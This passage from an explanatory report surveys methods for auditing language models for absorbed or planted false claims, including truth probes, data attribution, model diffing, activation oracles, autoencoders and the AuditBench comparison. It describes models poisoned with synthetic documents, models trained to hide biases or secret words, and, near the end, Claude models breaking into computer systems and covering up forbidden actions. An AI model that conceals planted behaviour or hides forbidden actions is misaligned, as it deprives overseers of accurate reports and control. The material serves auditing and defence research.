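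Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released new models since the duty began in August 2025. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce the duty, so more companies may have complied since. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

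### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to sort statements into those the model treats as true and those it treats as false. To build one, an auditor collects a few hundred true and false statements that the model almost certainly gets right. The auditor runs each statement through the model and saves the activations from one layer at the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. This produces a list of several thousand numbers for each statement, which the auditor labels "true" or "false".

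The auditor then fits a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the coefficients and b is a constant. Fitting the regression means choosing w and b so that known true statements score close to 1 and known false ones close to 0, without changing the language model.

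Suppose there are only two activations, with fitted values w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −0.5. The suspect statement, that cakes bake at 450°F, produces activations of 1.2 and 0.4. The total is −0.5 + 2.4 − 0.4 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The statement that cakes bake at 350°F produces activations of 0.3 and 0.9, for a total of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31. According to this probe, the model treats the false temperature as true and the right one as false.

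The regression finds a pattern in how the model's activations differ between two groups of statements, but it doesn't check those statements against a cookbook or any other outside source. The pattern matches the facts only because the auditor chose statements that the model has right. If the model has absorbed a false claim, its activations for that claim should resemble those for the true statements, and the probe will classify the claim as true. A probe can therefore help show that a model has absorbed a claim the auditor knows to be false, but the auditor can't use it to determine whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

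A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with truth in its training statements, such as familiar wording, so it makes sense to test it on different statements before trusting it. In the oven example, an auditor could add other obviously wrong temperatures and correct ones for bread and roast meat. If the probe classifies them all as true, its result for 450°F is uninformative.

### What probes find in models with planted claims

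Slocum and colleagues tried probes on the models they had trained on synthetic documents. They fitted a logistic regression to activations from a middle layer of the altered Llama 70B, using 200 true and false items based on DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. They confirmed that the probe worked on other simple statements, then applied it to pairs of answers, one matching the planted claim and the other the truth.

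The researchers counted a claim as successfully planted only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the true one as false. This happened at a high rate for every kind of claim except the most blatant. As far as the probe could tell, the model now treated the original fact as false, rather than, for example, accepting two temperatures for baking cakes.

A reversed pair like this is useful evidence of an absorbed claim if the auditor already knows that 450°F is wrong. But the researchers got the same result when they put a false claim in the original model's instructions without any training, even though that model often dropped the claim when challenged. An ordinary probe may therefore reflect what the model has just read. An auditor should run the probe with no instructions or documents in the conversation and should also challenge the model, because in these experiments a challenge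 distinguished absorbed claims from those in the instructions better than the probe did.

The researchers also built a stricter probe to find out whether anything inside the model still distinguished planted falsehoods from facts. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 subjects they had not planted, for a total of 60. They trained a probe on 59 subjects, with the planted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for each subject, so no probe was trained on the label for the claim it had to judge.

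Without planted true claims, the probe could succeed by detecting recent training on synthetic documents. When the researchers left those claims out, the probe caught more of the false events dated before the model's knowledge cutoff, when its original training data end. Some of that extra success probably came from detecting the method of planting rather than falsehood.

With the planted true claims included, the stricter probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. It probably missed the later events because the original training data contained nothing to contradict them, and many of these claims were plausible to the model from the start. Unfortunately, false news stories are often of this kind, while a probe can catch claims such as a false law of gravity, which would fool few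 people anyway.

A probe's ability to separate a planted claim from a true one doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the planted claim. Slocum and colleagues examined the stricter probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. They found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. They suspect that it also exploited how often the synthetic documents used words for surprise.

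Auditors also can't easily build the stricter probe for an ordinary chatbot, because it needs correctly labelled examples of falsehoods the model has absorbed. They could plant some in a copy of the model, but the probe might then recognise only planted claims. For a falsehood the model picked up from the web, the ordinary probe is the more realistic option.

### Earlier work on edited facts

Before researchers planted claims with thousands of documents, many altered facts in a model by editing its weights directly. Knowledge-editing methods calculate a small change to the weights that replaces one of the model's answers with another, such as the wrong city for the Eiffel Tower. Someone could use such a method to put a falsehood in an open model and then share the altered copy online.

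*Has this Fact been Edited?* tested whether an auditor could detect edited facts. The researchers edited two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with four editing methods and two collections of facts. They attempted 1,000 edits in each of the 16 combinations and kept those that worked. For each fact, they recorded the model's activations and its 1,000 highest next-word probabilities. They then trained a classifier on 63 edited facts and 63 unedited ones.

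The classifier's F1 score depended heavily on the editing method. It reached 98 percent for a method called ROME but ranged from about 54 to 81 percent for another called MEND. ROME made the model unusually confident about the edited facts, which made them easier to detect. MEND also raised the model's confidence in unedited facts, so the edited ones stood out less.

An auditor needs a classifier that can detect edits the auditor doesn't already know about. The researchers trained theirs on edits they had made to the original models, then tested it on edited versions that someone else had further trained to follow instructions. It did about as well as before. But when they also changed the collection of facts, the F1 score for one editing method fell as low as 7 percent.

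The classifier also assumes that the auditor knows which original model and which editing method the attacker used. The paper left claims introduced through further training to future work, so it didn't test the kind that Slocum and colleagues studied. They found that an editing method rarely gave a model a coherent new belief, while training on documents often did, so an attacker who wanted a lasting falsehood would have reason to train the model on documents.

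This classifier would miss most absorbed claims because it separates facts that someone changed after pretraining from facts that the model learned during pretraining. If a model learned 450°F from web pages during pretraining, the correct label for that claim would be "unedited".

### Searching the training text

Once an auditor has established that a model has absorbed a claim, they can use training data attribution to help find out why. This means estimating which training documents caused a given output. The simplest approach is to search the training text for pages that make the claim.

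BM25, a widely used search formula, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives more weight to rare words. A search for "cake" and "450°F" would find many of the relevant pages. It would miss pages that give the temperature as 230°C or gas mark 8 unless the auditor searched for these too. It would also return pages warning that 450°F is far too hot.

This kind of search requires access only to the training text, not to the model. For a commercial chatbot, an auditor can search a public archive such as Common Crawl instead, as DFRLab did for Pravda, assuming the developer used much of the same material. A match shows that the claim was available to learn, but not that the page affected the model. The claim may also have appeared elsewhere in the training data, or the page may not have been included.

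### Estimating a document's influence

Gradient-based methods try to measure a document's effect on the model directly. Training on a document changes the model's weights so that the document's words become more probable. The gradient describes this change with one number for each weight, which indicates how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the model's error on the document. An auditor can calculate a second gradient for the suspect answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more probable.

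The usual formula is

influence of d on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where d is the training document, q is the question with its answer, L is the model's error and ∇L is the gradient of that error. H, the Hessian, describes how the effects of the weights depend on one another. For a large model it has far too many entries to compute in full, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

Without H, the formula is a sum of products. Suppose a model has only two weights and its gradient for the answer "450°F" is (−2, 1). A cake blog has the gradient (−1, 0.5), so its influence is (−2 × −1) + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5. A pizza page has the gradient (1, 1), so its influence is −2 + 1 = −1. Training on the blog made the false answer more probable, and training on the pizza page made it slightly less probable.

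These scores are estimates based on small changes to the finished model. Training takes a huge number of steps, and the same document might have had a different effect at an earlier one.

### Retraining without the suspect documents

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect documents and ask the question again. If the new model answers 350°F, those documents were responsible. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *DATE-LM* that removing one document at a time takes too much computation to be practical for language models. Even approximate versions of this test require retraining the model hundreds of times.

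An auditor with a short list of suspected sources can remove them all from the training data at once and train only one new model. For a model the size of the leading chatbots, almost no one but the developer can do even that.

It takes less compute to do the opposite and add the suspect documents to the training of a model that doesn't yet make the claim. Waight and colleagues did this when they trained Llama 2 on Chinese state news. If the model starts to answer 450°F, the documents can cause the error. They may not have caused it in the chatbot under investigation, since other pages could have had the same effect.

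### Finding planted errors in a small collection

Since nobody knows the source of most claims in a real model, researchers test attribution methods by planting claims and trying to trace them. Tracing can be fairly easy when the training set is small. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed 100 examples containing a factual error with 900 sound ones. One version replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na, and another replaced Canada with Korea. After training on the mixture, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters repeated the error in 78 to 87 percent of test questions.

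The researchers then tried to trace each wrong answer back to the faulty examples. Their method compares activations and the gradient for those activations, and ignores the gradient for all the weights. Of the 100 examples it ranked highest, 88 to 98 percent were faulty, depending on the model and the error. For a standard influence function, the figure was 28 to 43 percent.

Their method can also highlight individual words. When a model answered that Na was the element with atomic number 47, the method traced the answer to a training example that described the denarius, an ancient Roman coin, as "nearly pure Na", and highlighted the false symbol. An auditor could then correct that one word and keep the rest of the document. The researchers ran a separate test on harmful training data, after updating all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method took 0.43 hours, compared with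 140 hours for a leading gradient method.

However, a tenth of the training examples contained the same error, which would be an unusually large share of the web. The comparison also left out ordinary text search. Searching the thousand examples for "Na" might have worked nearly as well, because most of them had nothing to do with chemistry.

### When the wording doesn't match

Text search does well in many attribution tests because the question and the source share unusual words. To make the test harder for text search, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The models therefore learned false facts, which makes the test unusually relevant to tracing absorbed claims.

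With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 ranked 31 percent of the supporting documents in its top 50 results. Comparing the directions of gradients found 63 percent, and so did the much simpler method of comparing activations. Multiplying the gradients without adjusting for their length found only 23 percent.

Finding one source was much easier than finding them all. Jiao and colleagues also measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct document is always at the top of the list and 0.5 if it is always second. BM25 scored 0.83 and the comparison of gradient directions scored 0.97. An auditor could therefore often find an example of a page that taught the model 450°F, but would miss many of the pages when trying to remove the claim from the training data.

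No method was best at every task. In another test, the researchers looked for unsafe training examples among harmless ones. A method that compares activations scored 0.99 out of 1 at ranking the unsafe examples first, but 0.59 after the researchers added safe examples written in a similar style. Pages that debunk a false claim could cause the same problem, since they discuss the same subject in much the same words.

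Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built such lookalikes in *DataDignity*. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist, then trained nine open models on them. For each article they also made rewritten versions with the same facts, and "anti-documents" that kept the topic and much of the wording but changed or deleted the facts needed to answer the test questions. An attribution method succeeded if it ranked a genuine source among its top ten documents.

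The researchers compared eleven kinds of text search with two methods of their own. One combines text search with the model's activations. The other is a scorer they trained on answers whose sources they knew and tested on articles it had not been trained to match.

| How the researchers asked the question | Best text search | Search plus activations | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
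| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The trained scorer was clearly better on average, but found a source for fewer than one in five indirect questions. Absorbed claims can matter most in indirect uses, such as the smart-oven code in the cake experiment. An auditor who starts from that code would do better to identify the claim first, ask the model about it directly, and trace that answer.

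Training the scorer also requires thousands of answers with known sources, which an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't have. And real training sets are far larger, with many millions of documents.

According to the paper, a document's high rank in the list is evidence that it supports the answer, but doesn't prove that it caused the answer. A page that the model learned nothing from can rank highly because it makes the same claim as a page that did affect the model.

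### When many documents repeat the claim

The experiments so far don't separate the effect of repetition from other differences between collections. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied one property at a time. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns the same value, putting each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. In some versions they added distractors, documents that copied the format of the test question but were about a different function.

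For a fact with N source documents, the researchers counted how many of them ranked in the top N results. TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90 percent of the source documents when each fact had one, but less than 10 percent when each had 50. EK-FAC, another gradient method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's score almost to zero, however many source documents there were. On a harder task involving invented rules for sorting objects, no standard gradient method found more than 32 percent.

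BM25 did well throughout, because the functions and rules had distinctive names and words. Jiao and colleagues had deliberately removed such clues, which would explain why their results seem to conflict with this. Whether text search is enough depends on the claim. A search for Roman concrete and methane would quickly find documents behind one of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted. Text search would have more trouble with the false report that Kansas voters passed an abortion amendment, because it uses almost the same words as accurate reports that they rejected it.

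Yu and colleagues attributed much of the gradient methods' trouble to averaging over all the words in a document. A document may have hundreds of words, of which only a few state the fact, so those few have little effect on the average. A wrong temperature in a long blog post about a birthday party, for example, could be missed this way.

The usual measure of error makes this worse. It is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word in the document. The alternative that Yu and colleagues recommend is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

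gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

If the model gives "450°F" a probability of 0.99 when processing the blog, the usual gradient for that word is a hundredth the size of the alternative gradient. When the model has learned a claim thoroughly, standard methods can therefore detect very little influence even from a document that helped teach it.

The researchers changed the measure and then scored each document by only its most influential words. With both changes, the share of source documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one case with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the share rose from 1 percent to 100 percent. Changing the measure alone moved one source document from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

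They also checked whether the better rankings identified documents that affected the model's answers. On an existing set of factual questions, they removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. The new measure raised the largest drop for TRAK from 8 to 40 percent, and both changes together raised EK-FAC's from 30 to 46 percent. This is the study's most convincing result because it measures cause and effect in collections that the researchers hadn't designed themselves.

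Expecting the same results from a commercial model would still be risky. The invented facts came at the end of training, when their effect was fresh, and each answer was a single token. The main set of comparisons took about 2,400 hours of processing on powerful chips, for a model with only 4 billion parameters.

### Why a widespread claim has no single source

Better rankings can't solve the problem of many pages making the same claim. If there are thousands, removing any one of them changes almost nothing in the model, even when together they are entirely responsible for the model learning it.

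Suppose that a model's log-odds of answering 450°F start at −5 and rise by 0.01 for every page that makes the claim. With 1,000 such pages, the log-odds are 5 and the probability of the false answer is 99.3 percent. Removing pages and retraining would have the following effect:

| Pages removed | Probability of answering 450°F |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 98.2% |
| 500 | 50.0% |
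| 1,000 | 0.7% |

Removing one page lowers the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points, so an auditor who tested the pages one by one would conclude that none of them mattered. In real training, pages differ in their effects and some contradict the claim, but the experiments on invented facts and planted claims also suggest that many small increases in probability add up.

A false claim may therefore have no single source page, so it makes more sense to look for a group of pages. Attribution is most promising when someone has planted the claim in a limited number of similar documents, as Alber and colleagues did with medical articles. For a popular myth, the group may include much of what has been written on the subject.

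A developer who finds such a group can leave it out of the next model's training data, though pages that make the claim in other words may remain. Screening data in advance is also only a partial solution, since Anthropic reported in October 2026 that harmful training material can pass a safety screen.

An auditor can still investigate where the group of pages came from. Shared phrases, dates and links may show that most of the pages were copied from one another. The auditor can't learn the claim's history from the model's weights, and the original source might be a misprint in an old cookbook that no crawler collected.

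## Searching a model for false claims nobody has named

An auditor who suspects that a model has absorbed the 450°F claim can test for it in a few minutes. Without a specific claim to test, the job is much harder, because there is no limit to the number of claims a model could have wrong. A benchmark covers only the questions its writers thought of, and a cooking test may not include a question about whether the butter should be frozen.

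Auditors can compare many of a model's answers with references, or they can look inside the model for signs of what it has learned. Looking inside works very well on models that researchers have altered in one narrow way, but there is much less evidence that it would find a false claim absorbed from the ordinary web.

### Auditing from answers alone

The most familiar way to audit a model is to ask it many questions with known answers, such as the 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems that revealed 172 errors shared by four models. This gives a good estimate of how often a model is wrong on a subject, but it is unlikely to find any particular error.

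Suppose a model can state a million separate claims and an auditor checks 3,000 of them at random. The chance that the oven temperature is among them is 0.3 percent. Even a perfect score would leave a lot of room for error. If a share p of the claims is false, the chance of finding no false claim in n checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. With 3,000 checks, that is 0.1 percent, so a model with a perfect score could still have 1,000 of its million claims wrong.

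An auditor can also have the model write out what it has learned as a database. The auditor asks for facts about a subject in a fixed form, such as "sponge cake, oven temperature, 450°F", then does the same for each new name in the answer, until no new names appear or the budget is spent. A program merges duplicates and compares the resulting entries with a reference database. Asking about each mismatch again in new conversations helps separate absorbed claims from confabulations.

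The advantage is that the auditor no longer has to think of the subjects. In the cake experiment, asking for everything about cakes could have brought up the frozen butter and the vinegar as well as the temperature.

Checking is the expensive part. If a checker marked 2.9 percent of claims as contradicted, as Gemini 4 Argon did in the peer-review study, it would flag 29,000 of a million extracted claims, and perhaps half of those flags would be false alarms. Niwa and colleagues paid their annotators $7.50 per claim. At that rate, having people recheck the flagged claims would cost about $218,000, compared with $7.5 million for the whole database. A leading developer could easily afford $218,000, but most outside researchers could not.

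The comparison also can't catch an error that the reference shares, or one on a subject the reference leaves out.

Comparing two separate audits can give a rough estimate of how many false claims both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 false claims, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second audit found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the false claims, there are about 100 in total. The two audits found 58 between them, so about 42 remain unfound. The true total is probably higher, because audits that use similar questions and references tend to miss the same claims.

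### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing narrows the search by comparing a model before and after further training to find what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a single subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Slocum, one of the researchers, trained the models with false claims, including the ones about cakes.

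The method takes four steps:

1. Run 10,000 ordinary texts through both versions of the model, and save the activations from the middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the altered model's, δ = h(finetuned) − h(base), and average the result over all the texts. This gives one average for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that has the model repeat words, and see which words come out.
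4. Add the average to the altered model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. This is called steering. A program looks for the greatest strength at which the answers still make sense.

Averaging works because most differences depend on the text and cancel out. Suppose there are only two activations. On one text they go from (1.0, 0.2) to (1.5, 0.1), and on another from (0.4, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0). The differences are (0.5, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.1), and their average is (0.5, 0). The changes in the second activation cancel, leaving only the change common to both texts.

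In a small Gemma model trained on the false cake documents, the third step produced words such as "culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake-baking method.

The experiments covered 33 altered models, based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the models had false facts implanted. The others had been trained to give dangerous advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, received the words and the steered answers and could send a few prompts to both the original and the altered model. It then had to describe what the further training was about.

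Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. For false facts, a description that named only the general topic earned a 2, and a higher grade required specific claims, such as the 450°F oven.

| What the auditing agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

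The paper's abstract describes the last column as an improvement of more than 30 times in naming specific details. The exact multiple is unreliable because, with five runs per model, 1 percent is only one or two runs. But the gap is large, even though the agent without activation differences had ten times as many prompts.

In the example from the small Gemma model, the agent scored a 3. It identified technical baking instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms and heating techniques. That is an excellent lead for an auditor who would otherwise have no idea which subject to investigate. The auditor would still have to ask the model about cakes and check its answers against a cookbook, because the activation differences don't show whether a claim is false. Training on an accurate baking manual would presumably leave much the same trace.

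### When the trace disappears

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. The training documents are all about the same subject, so a model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. To test this, they removed the part of the activations that pointed along the average difference. Three models then got worse at predicting the documents they had been trained on, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

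If this explanation is right, more varied training should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers trained three small models on 40,000 false documents plus different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding as few as 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 ordinary texts, none of the auditing agents averaged above a grade of 2. The ordinary text also made the smallest Llama model absorb the false claims less strongly, but much less so in the other two models.

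Slocum and colleagues used the same equal mixture in their main experiments, and their models still relied on most of the planted claims. So a false claim can remain firmly embedded in a model after most of the trace has gone. But the mixing experiments used models with at most 2 billion parameters, and the trace may fade differently in larger ones.

The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no trace. This is expected if the trace comes from a single repeated subject, but it makes the method less promising for auditing commercial chatbots.

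Model diffing is better suited to checking an altered copy of an open model that someone has shared online. The auditor doesn't need the exact version the copy came from. When the researchers compared ten altered chat models with the raw models, which had no chat training, the agent did about as well as it had with the exact versions.

A claim absorbed during pretraining is harder to find by comparing versions of the model, because there is no version from just before the model learned it. An auditor with saved intermediate versions could compare two of them, but the model will have learned about thousands of subjects in between, so a few hundred pages about hot ovens would hardly affect the average difference between the two.

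### Asking a second model about the activations

An activation oracle gives plain-language answers to questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by training a copy of the model they wanted to read. The copy learned from about a million examples to accept activations in place of some words in its prompt. Some examples were questions about the instructions the original model had received, and some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the copy had to give the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours of computing on one powerful chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

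The researchers then tested whether the oracles could read facts that existed only in a model's weights. They invented 100 people, gave each a favourite food, sport, drink and so on, and trained models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" followed by one of the names, passed the model's activations to an oracle, and asked it, for example, what this person's favourite food was.

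The oracles were right about 14 percent of the time for the open models, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training. They were right 35 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. But the models that had learned the biographies got more than 80 percent right when the researchers asked them directly.

Asking the model directly is therefore better when it has no reason to hide the answer. A model that has absorbed the 450°F claim will state it to anyone who asks about cakes. But the auditor doesn't know which question to ask, and an oracle doesn't solve this problem because it also has to be asked the right question.

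One experiment by Karvonen and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They gave the oracle the difference between two versions of a model and asked only what was happening in the text. The six altered models had learned to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and half of their training data was ordinary chat. An agent with the oracle's answers averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject, such as risky investments. That was roughly the same as with the method of Minder and colleagues, and slightly better than an agent that could only chat. Some trace of what a model learned can therefore survive when half of the training data is ordinary chat, at least in models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with this kind of training.

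### How far to trust an oracle's answer

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and had four oracles name the word from the models' activations. There were 20 possible words and 6,000 attempts for each oracle and method.

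| Measure of the oracle's confidence | AUROC across the four oracles |
|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities for each word on a list of candidates | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22 percent of its answers were right. In an example with the secret word "blue", another stated 100 percent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement among repeated answers was 75 percent for the right one and 10 percent for the wrong one.

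The list of candidates worked best and also made the answers more accurate. The oracles gave the right word 53 to 65 percent of the time when choosing from the list, compared with 22 to 43 percent when writing freely. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list rules out.

An auditor looking for unknown false claims has no list of claims to check. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case, and suggest sorting the oracle's answers by agreement or probability and checking the most confident ones by hand. This would save work, but the auditor would still miss any subject the answers didn't mention. They also cite earlier tests on safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-form answers were too vague to check.

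Training an oracle on the particular model under investigation can make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, using Qwen3-8B and five secret words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. The rate fell to 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word, and to 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word.

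The damage was specific to the secret word of the model each oracle was trained on. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and a "moon" oracle did the reverse. A simple classifier could still detect the missing word in the oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle even though it was absent from the answer. Removing part of the oracle's training from its middle layers restored some of the accuracy.

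The experiment covered only one model and five words, so it can't show how common such blind spots are. But it gives auditors a reason to test an oracle on claims they have planted themselves before they are reassured when it reports nothing. If an oracle starts as a copy of the same model, an absorbed claim is present throughout its training. Nobody has tested whether that also produces a blind spot, but the copy will have absorbed the same false claim, so it may not flag a cake baked at 450°F as strange.

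### Translating activations without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these at Anthropic from two copies of the model. One copy turns a set of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the text has to carry as much of the information as possible. The researchers measure the match as

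1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

which is 0 if the second copy does no better than always giving the average, and 1 if it rebuilds the activations perfectly. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require a description to be true. The descriptions often mention people, quotations or documents that don't appear in what the model was reading. General themes were right more often than specific details. For example, a description might correctly identify Korean dynastic records but then name a chronicle that the text never mentions. A claim that came up at several neighbouring tokens was also more likely to be right than one that came up once, so an auditor who reads "450°F" in a single description should treat it only as a lead.

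The strongest result for finding unknown false claims comes from a test with an invented study. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about the study, a supposed Oxford paper listing 52 biases in the systems that score chatbots' answers during training. One listed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

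Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on this model using only general text, with none of the documents about the Oxford study. The study still sometimes appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions, even for prompts as general as a question about the model's hidden goal. An auditing agent that could use the autoencoder and chat with the model was able to work out why the model behaved oddly, without seeing its training data. A typical successful run started with chocolate appearing in a recipe.

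However, the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned the scoring systems, though it did mention some of the individual biases. Agents that could search the pretraining text found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help them. When an auditor has the training data and some idea of what to search for, other methods are unlikely to do better than a plain search.

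The researchers also used the tool on faults that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

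Another fault was closer to an absorbed false claim. Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem even though its working repeatedly produced 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers attached, and used the autoencoder to investigate.

These cases show that the tool can help with real training errors. But in both, the model's obviously strange behavior gave the researchers a place to look, which they wouldn't have with a chatbot that recommends 450°F in its usual tone.

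Looking everywhere instead would take a lot of computing power. Training an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 powerful chips a day and a half. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor would have to choose which conversations to read, and would again need to have thought of the right subject.

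### How the tools compare across many models

Each of these methods did well in tests that its own developers chose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many tools on the same 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. None of the habits was a false belief about the world, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the tools find false claims a model has absorbed.

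The researchers gave half of the models their habit through synthetic documents that described it, and the other half through example conversations that showed it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its habit. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor and submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

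| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text rather than replying to a user. It worked because a second model wrote many different openings. When the auditor had to write its own openings, the tool made no difference, mainly because the auditor didn't use it in two-thirds of the runs.

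Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger method, they hurt more than they helped. They can still help a lot with a particular model. Auditors with only chat noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 14 for those with an activation oracle and 15 for those with the helper model's prompts.

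The results for Petri illustrate how a fixed set of questions can help auditors find some habits but distract them from others. Petri tests models with scenarios written in advance, many of which involve opportunities for sabotage. Auditors who read its transcripts detected a habit of giving in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for auditors without the transcripts. But they detected a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for auditors without the transcripts. They spent much of their time testing ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, and explored less on their own.

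The training method mattered as much as the choice of tool. Text completion with a helper exposed 83 to 87 percent of the habits in models trained on documents, probably because those models readily continue text in the documents' style. On models trained with conversations and the stronger concealment, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

Models with planted false claims also learned from synthetic documents, so they are probably in the group that is easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that all their models may be easier to audit than one whose faults arose from its training as a whole. Each of their models also had one planted habit, and the auditor had ten guesses at what it was. A commercial chatbot may have absorbed thousands of false claims, too many for ten guesses to cover.

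### What developers look for in practice

AI developers use tools like these mostly to look for dangerous behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

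Lindsey gives two main reasons for looking inside models now. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has to find out why. Anthropic already monitors its models using tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

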